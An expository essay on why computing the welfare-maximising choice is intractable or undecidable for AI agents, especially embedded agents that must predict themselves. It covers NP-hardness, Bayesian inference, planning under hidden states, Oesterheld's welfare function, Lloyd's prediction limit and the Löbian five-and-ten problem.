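# The computational intractability of collective-welfare decisions for AI agents that must predict themselves

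## What must an agent compute to do what is best for everyone?

In a collective-welfare decision, an agent looks for the option that would turn out best for everyone affected. Philosophers usually debate whether people ought to choose this way and what makes a life go well. Making the choice is also a computation, and computational complexity theory studies how much work a computation takes. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) applied that theory to the main schools of moral philosophy, with artificial agents in mind, and concluded that most of the problems they pose take too much computation to solve exactly. An agent that belongs to the world it is trying to improve faces the further difficulty of predicting its own behaviour.

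### The welfare formula

In the standard form of the calculation, the agent chooses the action a for which this sum is largest:

Σₛ P(s | a) × W(s)

The letter s stands for an outcome, a full account of how things turn out, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the agent takes action a. The welfare function W gives each outcome a single number for how good it is for everyone affected. Here it adds up the welfare of n people, so W(s) = w₁(s) + w₂(s) + … + wₙ(s), where wᵢ(s) measures how well person i fares. Many philosophers and economists doubt that one scale can measure the welfare of different people, but the computational problem arises even if it can.

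Suppose forty hospitals run the same AI system, and each installation decides every week which patients get a scarce drug. In a typical week, a hospital has thirty patients who need the drug and ten courses in stock. An installation can also send part of its stock elsewhere. The hospital managers can anticipate what the system will do, and they order and report their supplies accordingly.

To apply the formula, the system has to list its options, predict what each would lead to, evaluate the results and compare them. With two options, the arithmetic is simple. If one allocation has an 80 per cent chance of yielding 90 years of healthy life and a 20 per cent chance of yielding 40, its expected welfare is 80. A riskier allocation with even chances of 120 and 30 has an expected welfare of 75, so the system chooses the safer one.

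The real lists are longer, with 30,045,015 ways to pick ten patients out of thirty at each hospital. A planner choosing for all forty hospitals at once would have about 10²⁹⁹ combinations, before counting transfers of stock. Prediction looks even harder, because if each of the 1,200 patients either recovers or does not, every option has about 10³⁶¹ possible outcomes.

Adding up welfare makes the calculation easier because the expected total equals the sum of each person's expected welfare. The system therefore needs only 1,200 individual forecasts per option and never has to write out the joint outcomes. A welfare function that depended only on the worst-off patient could not be split up this way. But one patient's prospects may depend on who else is infectious and which wards are full, and theorems show that even a single forecast of this kind can be intractable.

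### How the work grows

A problem can have many options and still be easy to solve. Suppose every patient needs one course, and each patient's benefit does not depend on who else gets the drug. The system can then rank the thirty patients by expected benefit and treat the top ten, without examining most of the 30 million possible groups.

The shortcut fails once the patients' benefits interact. For example, treating one child may protect her brother, so that a second course in the same family does less good than it would elsewhere. Stenseke illustrates the problem with a salad bar. Picking each ingredient for its own taste works well until two of them clash, as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple do. If any combination can taste better or worse than its parts suggest, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination, and thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 of them.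 Considering one per second would take about 34 years.

Each extra ingredient doubles the number of combinations. This exponential growth outpaces any plausible improvement in hardware. A machine that tries a billion combinations a second can try every combination of thirty ingredients in about a second. Fifty ingredients take it thirteen days, sixty take thirty-seven years, and eighty take about 38 million years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more ingredients in the same time. A method whose steps grow as the square of the number of ingredients, which is one kind of polynomial growth, would need 6,400 steps for eighty.

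Theorists count steps, not seconds, and ask how the count grows with the size of the input. The choice of machine matters little, since the numbers of steps that any two reasonable computer designs need differ at most polynomially. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. This convention is imperfect, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of size n is polynomial but useless. Still, it identifies fairly well the problems that a bigger computer can make solvable.

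### Hard problems and problems with no algorithm

Complexity theorists mostly work with yes-or-no questions, and a welfare decision is easily turned into one, such as "Is there an allocation with an expected welfare of at least 500?" The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Here, an allocation that reaches 500 is such a proof, provided that its expected welfare can be computed quickly. A "no" need not have a short proof, because it means that every possible allocation falls below 500.

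Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300.

A problem is NP-hard if a program can quickly translate every problem in NP into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. When patients need different amounts of the drug, the hospitals' task of choosing the best group to treat with a fixed stock is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Ranking patients by benefit per vial may not find the best group, because it can leave too little of the drug to treat anyone else.

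This kind of hardness is less certain than the salad bar's. If tasting a combination is the only way to learn its value, no method can safely skip one. In the knapsack problem, a group's value is the sum of its members' benefits, and a clever enough program might use that rule to find the best group quickly. NP-hardness is evidence, but not proof, that no program can do this in every case.

In a longer exchange, the system might choose an allocation each week for a year, with the managers responding each time. It must determine whether it can choose each allocation, based on the responses so far, so that welfare stays above some level whatever the managers do. A program can check the possible sequences of moves one at a time and reuse the same memory, so it needs little memory even though there are exponentially many sequences. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with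 a polynomial amount of memory, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest among them. Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. Most theorists believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

Some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm does this correctly in every case. If some program H did, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when run on its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, whatever H outputs about this case is wrong, so H cannot exist.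 An agent that tries to predict its own choice faces a similar problem.

Problems of this kind are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case, however long it runs. Many individual cases are still easy, and the problem becomes decidable if it only concerns what a program does within a fixed number of steps. For example, one can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for a million steps. An agent that plans over a fixed period in a finite world will therefore usually face questions that are slow to answer but decidable. Undecidability arises when the agent reasons about programs with no limit on their running time.

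### What depends on P ≠ NP

Turing's theorem is unconditional, but NP-hardness rules out a fast general method only if P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. In his post of 3 December 2026, Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see it proved in his lifetime. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after one result that autumn, then raised it a point after another.

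In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis held that every method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches meets a long list of simple conditions, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm reduces the exponent to the order of n·log log n/√(log n), which makes its running time less than exponential but still far more than any polynomial. Being NP-hard therefore does not by itself mean that a problem requires exponential time. For some NP-hard problems, though, the best known methods are still exponential. The new algorithm does not improve on the best method for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities), which takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

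Aaronson's extra point came from the proof that VP ≠ VNP, by Anthropic and then OpenAI in November 2026. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes such as P and NP, because circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than programs in general. Hardness results for welfare decisions therefore still assume that P ≠ NP.

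### Near-best answers and ordinary cases

An undecidable problem has no algorithm, and an NP-hard one has no fast algorithm unless P = NP. NP-hard problems vary widely in how close a fast algorithm can get to the best answer.

The knapsack problem is one of the easiest NP-hard problems to approximate. A polynomial-time program can always find a group of patients whose total benefit is within 1 per cent of the maximum, or within 0.1 per cent with more computation.

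Now suppose that infection can pass between certain pairs of patients, and that a pair is safe once either patient has had the drug. Finding the fewest courses that make every pair safe is the vertex cover problem. One simple method is to pick any unsafe pair, treat both patients, and repeat until every pair is safe. Any successful plan must treat at least one patient from each pair picked, so this method never uses more than twice the minimum. Guaranteeing a better ratio, such as 1.99, on every input appears to be intractable. When Fortnow cited this limit in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), it rested on the unique games conjecture, an assumption he did not fully trust. OpenAI proved the conjecture in the batch of results that Fortnow described in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), so the limit now depends only on P ≠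 NP. The largest group of mutual friends is even harder to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee a group even one hundredth of its size.

All these limits concern the worst case. A problem counts as intractable if every method is slow on some inputs, even if those inputs never arise in a real hospital. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that existing solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. He adds that P = NP could be true by way of an algorithm too slow to use.

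In one large case of the travelling salesman problem, researchers showed that a route was close to the shortest possible almost a year before they settled the exact answer. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter, which is less than 0.01 per cent. Closing that gap took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work on a single computer. A dispatcher could have used the route from the day Helsgaun found it. Likewise, if an agent sharing out medicine would find the best option a year too late, a limit on how much better that option could be may be more useful than the option itself.

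### Where the agent enters its own calculation

So far, the agent could have been a planner looking at the hospitals from outside. But P(s | a) describes the whole world after action a, including the agent. Self-reference here means that the facts an agent must predict depend on its own decision or reasoning. It can arise in four ways.

The good that an agent does by supplying a course of a drug this week may depend on whether it also supplies the follow-up dose next week. To forecast the benefit of supplying the drug now, the agent therefore has to predict its own future decisions.

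The agent must also account for its copies, the other running instances of the same decision program. Copies make the same choice when given the same input. If one installation sends its spare stock to the region with the worst outbreak, every installation that receives the same figures does so too.

Other people also predict the agent. Managers who expect the system to favour hospitals with empty shelves have a reason to report their shelves as empty, so the system's data depend on how managers expect it to use them.

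Finally, comparing allocations takes time and computing power. The patients wait while the system does this, and some of them will get sicker before it finishes.

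## How hard is the calculation before self-reference enters?

Suppose a planner outside the hospitals directs all forty of them, and nobody inside tries to predict its decisions. This removes self-reference, but the planner still has to choose among combinations of actions, forecast the results of each, and allow for facts it cannot see. It also needs a welfare function. Each of these tasks can be intractable on its own.

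### Combining actions

Stenseke isolates the choice among actions by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that computes in a single step how much good an action would do. With n actions, the agent queries the oracle about each in turn and remembers the best result so far. Stenseke counts 3 + 5n machine steps for this, so twice as many actions take about twice as long. If each action has several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the agent makes one query per value and adds up the results, which still takes polynomial time.

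The calculation gets harder when the agent can combine actions. Actions can interact, as salad ingredients do, so the agent has to evaluate pairs as well as single actions. Order can matter too, since testing a patient before giving her the drug is different from testing her afterwards. Even so, there are only n² ordered plans of one or two actions. If a plan may contain any number of actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans ignoring order, as with the salads. If order matters, the number grows like n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.

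| Available actions | Plans of one or two actions, in order | Plans of any size, order ignored | Plans of any size, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 900 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7.2 × 10³² |

If the values follow no pattern, the agent has to ask all these questions, as at the salad bar. Actual welfare functions presumably have descriptions much shorter than a list of every plan's value, and one might hope that a short description makes the best plan easy to find.

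A short description of the welfare function does not, in general, make the best plan easy to find. Suppose each action does one unit of good, but certain pairs of actions clash, and doing both actions in such a pair subtracts two units from the total. For thirty actions, this description consists of thirty values and a list of at most 435 clashing pairs. The best plan is the largest set of actions without a clash. If two actions count as friends when they don't clash, finding this set is the same problem as finding the largest group of mutual friends, so it is just as hard to solve and to approximate.

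### Many people and long horizons

*On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005), an early analysis, compares how much computation is needed to judge actions by different ethical standards, and finds that consequentialism needs more than hedonism. Its model has N agents, M available actions and L time steps. If each agent picks one action at every step, there are Mᴺ joint choices per step and Mᴺᴸ possible histories. Two hospitals that each choose among three options every week have 3⁴ = 81 possible histories over two weeks, which a person could write out by hand. Forty hospitals that each week either keep their spare stock or send it away have 2²⁰⁸⁰ possible histories over a year, or about 10⁶²⁶.

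*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives Reynolds's bound as O(MNL), where the O means "grows no faster than, up to a constant factor". The formula has probably lost an exponent, because the quoted passage also describes the task as taking exponential time, while the plain product MNL is only 4,160 in the large case. The count Mᴺᴸ fits that description.

The passage reached Yampolskiy through Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014). Brundage concluded from it that the calculation is infeasible even over a fairly short horizon with anything like the real number of agents. That conclusion is hasty. N appears in the exponent because the count leaves every agent's choice open, but a planner that knew how the other hospitals would respond could consider only one hospital's 2⁵² sequences of weekly decisions, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. A large number of histories also doesn't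 mean that every method has to go through them one by one. Different histories often lead to the same situation, and a program can work out the best way to continue from there once and reuse the answer.

Counting alone does not prove that a problem is hard. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, cite an analysis of action plans by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, who found that the utilitarian evaluation of a plan is PSPACE-complete. For consequentialism, this result is compatible with Reynolds's exponential estimate, because every problem in PSPACE is solvable in exponential time, although Stenseke and Balkenius describe the two as conflicting. The two analyses do disagree about whether following rules takes less computation.

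### Forecasting the effects of an action

The oracle leaves out the work of finding P(s | a), the probability of each outcome given the action. A common tool for this is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Each fact has a small table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no facts that lead up to a tram accident, including whether it is raining, whether the operators are stressed and whether someone pulls a lever. There are 256 combinations of answers, so a full probability table would need 255 independent numbers. The network needs only 22, because no fact has more than three direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries from each table gives the probability of any combination.

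Forecasting is easy when the network is a chain. Suppose an infection can spread along a row of wards. The first ward has a 10 per cent chance of infection. Every later ward has a 50 per cent chance if the ward before it is infected, and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. The second ward's chance is then 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 9.5 per cent. Repeating the calculation with 9.5 per cent instead of 10 gives about 9.3 per cent for the third. Each step needs only the previous ward's figure. A chain of n facts with v possible values each therefore takes about n × v² operations. Fifty wards, each either infected or not, take about 200 operations, although they have about 10¹⁵ possible joint states.

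Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in arbitrary networks is NP-hard. We can show this by turning a 3-SAT problem, with its n switches and its list of conditions, into a network. Each switch becomes a fact that is equally likely to be true or false. Each condition becomes a fact that depends on the switches it involves. A last fact is true if every condition holds and false otherwise. Its probability equals the share of switch settings that meet every condition, so it is above zero exactly when the problem has a solution. A fast program for computing these probabilities would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

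Most decisions need only a rough forecast, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard as well. Suppose a program could always estimate a probability with an error of less than 0.5, given whatever the agent has observed. We could give it the observation that the last fact in the network is true and have it estimate the probability that the first switch is on. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability must be above zero, so some solution has the switch on. If the estimate is lower, some solution has it off. We then fix the switch at that setting and repeat for the next one. After n estimates, the settings form a solution if one exists. So unless P = NP, no fast program can produce even this crude an estimate in every case.

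The observation is essential to this argument. Without an observation, a program can work through the network from causes to effects, drawing each fact at random using the probabilities in its table, and count how often the outcome occurs. About 18,500 runs are enough to estimate any single probability to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, however complex the network is. An agent that knew the present state of the world could therefore forecast many effects of its actions with little computation.

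Agents usually have to infer the present state from evidence such as test results, symptoms and stock reports. The obvious way to use this evidence is to discard every run of the program that does not match it. If the exact evidence observed had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, the program needs about a billion runs to get a single match.

Sampling can miss rare disasters even when there is no evidence to condition on. An action with one chance in ten million of killing 100 million people kills ten people in expectation, yet 18,500 runs will almost certainly not include the disaster. An error of one percentage point is harmless when the stakes are similar across outcomes, but under a welfare function that covers everyone, the stakes may differ by a factor of millions.

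### Planning around hidden facts

Forecasting becomes part of a larger problem when the agent acts repeatedly and learns as it goes. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The state and action determine the immediate gain in welfare and the probability of each next state. The agent looks for the best policy, a rule that specifies what it does in each situation it can distinguish.

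This problem is tractable if the agent can always see the current state. A program works backward from the last step. It finds the value of the best action in each state and uses those values to find the best actions one step earlier. With 100 states, ten actions and 52 weeks, the calculation takes about 5.2 million multiplications, even though there are 10⁵² possible sequences of actions. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the problem is among the hardest in P, so splitting the work among many processors probably cannot speed it up dramatically.

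But the time is polynomial in the number of states, which is about 10³⁶¹ if a state records whether each of the 1,200 patients is ill. A planner can describe such a process briefly by listing the facts that make up a state and what each action does to them, but this does not make planning tractable in general. Stenseke notes that the complexity of these problems ranges from well within P to classes that may need exponential memory, depending on how the process is described and what the agent can observe.

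Hidden facts make planning hard even when the number of states is small. If a planner cannot see whether a ward is infected and has only an unreliable weekly test, the best action may depend on the whole record of past results. After a year of positive or negative tests, there are 2⁵² possible records, and an optimal policy has to be right for all of them. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning over a limited number of steps with partly hidden states is PSPACE-complete. They also gave evidence that, however long an agent computes in advance, it cannot store its conclusions in a form that lets it act optimally with polynomial time and memory at each step.

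One response is to look only for policies short enough to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this makes the problem easier but still intractable. Calculating the exact expected welfare of one given small policy is complete for the class PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE. PP contains questions about whether more than half of a random process's possible runs end in "yes". A program can estimate a policy's value by simulating it, much as it can estimate a forecast when there is no evidence to account for. Finding the best small policy is harder, because the program must also search among the candidates. That problem is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems a program could solve by guessing a candidate and then using a device that answers PP questions.

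Other planning problems are also hard to approximate. In Stenseke's illustration, a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and any child left alone may get into mischief. A hospital with more deteriorating wards than specialists faces the same problem. Theorists call this a restless bandit problem, because each option can change even when the agent isn't attending to it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that the problem is PSPACE-hard even when nothing happens by chance. Their proof also shows that deciding whether the best achievable reward is above zero is PSPACE-hard. So unless P = PSPACE, no fast program can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward, because that guarantee would reveal whether the best reward was zero.

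All these planning problems have algorithms, however slow, as long as the number of steps is limited. When the number of steps is unlimited and the state is partly or wholly hidden, policy existence (whether any policy reaches a given level of expected value) is undecidable, according to a 1999 proof that *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits to Madani and colleagues. This holds even if the planner knows every probability in the model exactly.

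The result matters less if the agent discounts the future. Suppose each week yields between 0 and 1 units of welfare and counts 5 per cent less than the week before. All the weeks after the 149th then add up to less than 0.01 units, so a program can ignore them and still find a policy within 0.01 of the best, though it may take extremely long. Whether the best value reaches a threshold exactly remains undecidable. Many moral philosophers, however, think that a person's welfare matters equally whenever she lives. Under a welfare function that reflects this view, there is no guarantee that a program can ignore the distant future.

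### Where the welfare function comes from

So far we have assumed that the planner is given its welfare function. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) tries to derive one from a purely physical description of the world, in which nothing is labelled as a person. Preference utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. Formal versions in economics start with a list of agents and a utility function for each, which scores outcomes by how well they satisfy that agent's preferences. A physical description includes neither, so both have to be worked out from the arrangement of matter.

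Oesterheld's model world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each have one of a few possible values and all change together at every time step according to a fixed rule. A structure is any pattern on a finite set of cells. If a brain existed in such a world it would be a structure, but so is any random patch. To find out what a structure str "wants", Oesterheld treats each possible utility function u as a hypothesis about the purpose for which somebody might have chosen that structure. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of the hypothesis:

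P(u | str) = P(str | u) × P(u) / P(str)

P(str | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure. It is high if the structure promotes u well and few alternatives promote it as well. Disorder, for example, increases almost everywhere, with or without a given structure, so its increase is weak evidence that the structure has disorder as a goal. P(u) is the plausibility of the utility function before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests making it higher for simple functions, so that goals tailored to fit whatever a structure does get little weight.

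The welfare of a structure is the average score that these utility functions give to the whole history of the world, h, weighted by their probabilities:

U(str) = Σᵤ P(u | str) × u(h)

The global welfare function adds up U(str) over all structures at all times. Oesterheld includes even rocks and random patches in the sum, rather than first deciding which structures are alive or conscious. He expects the formula to assign them mainly constant utility functions, which give every history the same score and so cannot affect a choice.

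No algorithm can compute this function. For P(u), Oesterheld proposes Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that short computer programs can describe. Computing the prior exactly would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output, and no algorithm can determine this for every program (the halting problem). Running more programs for longer can improve an estimate of the prior, but in general no algorithm can compute how far the estimate still is from the true value.

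The sums over time steps and structures may also have infinitely many terms, so they may have no definite total. Even when they do, the total can depend on the order of addition. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.69, but the same terms add up to about 1.04 if two positive terms come before each negative one. Oesterheld proposes comparing two histories by adding up the differences between their corresponding terms. This avoids comparing one infinite total with another, though he accepts that some pairs of histories may remain incomparable.

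Much of the incomputability comes from the infinities. If the world had finitely many cells and time steps, and the planner considered a finite list of computable utility functions with computable probabilities, a program could in principle compute the whole sum. Computing it directly would still be infeasible, because even a ten-by-ten grid contains about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different sets of cells, each of which holds a structure at every time step.

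Oesterheld points out that the difficulty also makes his proposal harder to assess morally. Trivial structures with trivial preferences might dominate the total, but this is hard to check when nobody can compute the total. P(str | u) also presupposes an account of what a rational chooser would do, and decision theorists disagree about that.

### Are realistic cases easier?

One objection is that nearly all these theorems concern the worst case, which may never arise in a real network of hospital wards. Stenseke also deliberately focuses on exact solutions, partly because an analysis of approximate ones would have to specify how far from the best is acceptable. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what makes a case easy and how often easy cases occur in practice.

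Low treewidth is the most useful property for exact forecasting. Treewidth measures roughly how many facts a program has to track together as it moves through a network. A chain has a treewidth of one because the program only has to remember the previous ward. With n yes-or-no facts and a treewidth of w, the computation grows roughly as n × 2ʷ, so exact forecasting is practical at a treewidth of ten but prohibitive at 100.

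The world could have high treewidth even though most things directly affect only what is near them. If 10,000 people are arranged in a 100 by 100 square and each can infect only their nearest neighbours, the network has a treewidth of 100, so the standard exact method would take about 10³⁴ operations. Real contact networks also have long-distance links, because people commute and fly. In a random network where everyone has just a few contacts, treewidth typically grows in proportion to the population.

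Locality is also central to *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), which models moral problems as networks of people and other morally relevant entities that influence one another. The breadth b of a problem is the number of entities and links, and its depth H is the number of future steps the agent considers. Following one course of action to its end takes work proportional to H × b, because each entity responds only to its neighbours. Choosing the best course can mean repeating this work for exponentially many candidates. Kanwal and colleagues state that the growth can remain polynomial in H if interactions are sufficiently local, but they do not prove how local is sufficient. In the simplest version of their model, an agent with a fixed amount of computation has to look about half as far ahead if it doubles the breadth.

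Looking less far ahead can reverse the decision. In an example from Kanwal and colleagues, an online platform wants to reduce polarisation among five accounts. It can sanction only the two extremists, or also the account that connects them to two moderates. Over two steps, the broader sanction scores −0.088 and the narrower one −0.297, so the platform chooses the broader one. But resentment builds up later, and over an unlimited future the broader sanction scores −0.955 and the narrower one −0.634. They constructed the example to demonstrate a reversal, so it doesn't show how often reversals occur. Five accounts are easy to simulate, though, and the mistake comes entirely from looking only two steps ahead.

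A more promising property is that effects fade as they spread. If each person passes on only half of any influence, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten links, and the planner can ignore distant parts of the network with little error. Many everyday decisions may well have this property, such as which of two similar patients to see first. But some effects grow as they spread. An infection that each patient passes to two others reaches about a thousand new people in the tenth round. In weather and other chaotic systems, small differences can grow until they change the course of events. Decisions about epidemics, wars or new technologies matter so much for collective welfare partly because their effects can grow in this way, so the most important decisions may also be among those whose effects are least likely to fade.

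Uncertainty can also make forecasting easier. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that a program can approximate forecasts in polynomial time, even when they must take evidence into account, if no probability in the network's tables is too close to zero. The networks used in the hardness proofs violate this condition because they contain facts that follow with certainty from others. A network that models a hospital violates it too, because the probability that a patient receives an out-of-stock drug is zero.

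Practical successes are evidence that many cases are manageable. Bayesian networks have helped with medical diagnosis and weather forecasting, and programs that learn by trial and error have beaten the best human players at Go. But Go has a simple board, fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games without hurting anyone. Researchers can often make an intractable forecasting problem easy by leaving out some of the links between causes and effects. Stenseke warns that the simplified network may then no longer match the world. If it doesn't, an exact answer to the simplified problem may be wrong for the real one, however quickly the program finds it.

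Past success is also a poor guide when other people choose the cases. Cryptographers generate problems that they expect to be hard, although many problems of the same kind are easy. A hospital manager who wants to hide a surplus from the planner has a similar motive to file reports that fit many explanations. A method that worked on last year's data may fail once the people who supply the data know how it works.

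## What goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it predicts?

A planner that runs inside the hospitals is an embedded agent, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems such agents raise, contrasts them with a man playing a video game, who can hold the whole game in his head and treat it as a function from button presses to results. An embedded agent has no such function, because its own future action is part of the world it is trying to predict. As a result, its forecast can contradict its decision, simulating itself can take too long or never end, and reasoning by proof can lead it to reject the best option.

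### A forecast that the decision contradicts

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a minimal example called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent chooses between two options. Option A always gives a reward of 1/2. Option B gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses A, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows exactly what each option is worth, and always takes the one worth more. If it chooses A, then B is worth 1, so it should have chosen B. If it chooses B, then B is worth 0, so it should have chosen A. Either choice contradicts the assumption that it takes the better option, so no such agent can exist. A faster computer would not help, because the argument does not depend on how long the agent takes to decide.

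In the hospital example, suppose keeping some spare stock of the drug would certainly do 50 units of good. Sending it to another hospital would do 100 units if nurses are on duty there to give it, and none otherwise. That hospital's manager wants to discredit the system, so he runs a copy of its program the night before and puts nurses on duty only if the output is "keep". Whichever option the system then chooses, the other would have done more good.

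Oesterheld and colleagues call their offer extreme and unrealistic, but they point out that ordinary games share its features. Each player reasons about what the other will do and may gain by proving the other's prediction wrong.

The agent can still do reasonably well here, since a program that always chooses A gets a reward of 1/2, while one that always chooses B gets nothing. But the rule of comparing the two options' actual rewards fails. Agents that randomise, or that learn from a long series of such offers, can avoid the contradiction, though with drawbacks that a later section examines. Another remedy is to evaluate each option as if the agent takes it, which correctly gives 1/2 for A and 0 for B. But the agent then needs a sound way to reason about actions it will not take, which is surprisingly hard.

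### The cost of simulating oneself

An agent might try to find out what it will do by running its own program. The obstacle is the time this takes, not access to the program. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, a programmer can always write a program that has access to its own text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the theorem in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* to construct a program that simulates itself, though they find no evidence that current language models can do this in full.

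Suppose the system evaluates each of this week's options by simulating the decision it would make next week, and evaluates the options in each simulated decision the same way. With k options per decision, there are kᵈ simulated decisions at a depth of d weeks. Five options give 9,765,625 simulated decisions at ten weeks and about 2 × 10³⁶ at 52 weeks.

Storing results can prevent this growth, as it does in planning problems where the agent always sees the current state. With 100 possible situations, five options and ten weeks, the system needs only 5,000 evaluations. But this works only if different histories lead to the same situation. If an agent's choices depend on everything it remembers, each history leads to a different situation. Its designer can avoid this by basing its choices on a short summary of the past, but the summary may leave out something that matters.

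An agent that simulates its present decision never finishes. If it finished after T steps, those steps would include a complete run of the same program on the same input, which also takes T steps, plus at least one step to start the simulation. T would then be at least T + 1, which is impossible.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argued that no method of predicting decisions, even one that avoids simulating them, is always faster than the decision itself. He considered programs that must answer yes or no within a time limit, with silence counting as no. Suppose a forecaster could predict, within the same limit, what any of these programs would answer to any question. By Turing's argument about the halting problem, a program could then use the forecaster to predict its own answer and give the opposite one. This program takes hardly longer than the forecaster, so it is one of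 those the forecaster should predict correctly, but the prediction is wrong. Any method that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take longer than the program it predicts.

This is a limit on the speed of prediction, because anyone can predict a time-limited decision by running the program until its time runs out. Without a time limit, Lloyd's argument becomes a version of the halting problem, and no method, however slow, works for every program.

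Lloyd sometimes overstates his result, writing that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. He proves only that every general method is too slow for some decisions. His lunches at a restaurant in Santa Fe contradict the stronger claim, because he used to study the menu for a long time before ordering his usual chile rellenos, and his wife knew in advance what he would order.

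Physics has shortcuts of this kind too. Kepler's laws let us predict the orbit of a gas planet without tracking its molecules, as Krumm and Müller (2021) point out in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*. They conjecture that most computations have no such shortcut and that reproducing the output nearly always requires going through the same steps, but they could not settle the question. So nobody knows how often an agent could predict its own decisions with little computation.

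### A proof that makes itself true

The five-and-ten problem shows what can happen when an agent reasons about actions it will not take. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money. It knows its own program and how the world works. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

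*Embedded Agency* explains why the agent takes the 5 if it searches for long enough, even though the design looks safe. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". Suppose S has a proof within reach of the search. The agent finds the proof, takes the 5 and gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10, and in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent can carry out this argument in its own proof system.

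Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, is that if a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. To see why, take a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true". If L is provable, the system can combine L with the fact that L is provable to prove S. By assumption, S is true if it is provable, so S is true if L is provable. This is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. Since L is provable, S follows.

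The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the 5. S is true in the logician's sense because the agent never takes the 10, but it is a badly wrong prediction of what would happen if the agent did.

Limiting proof length does not remove the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem, which applies to searches that consider only proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is large enough, a suitable self-fulfilling statement has a proof within it.

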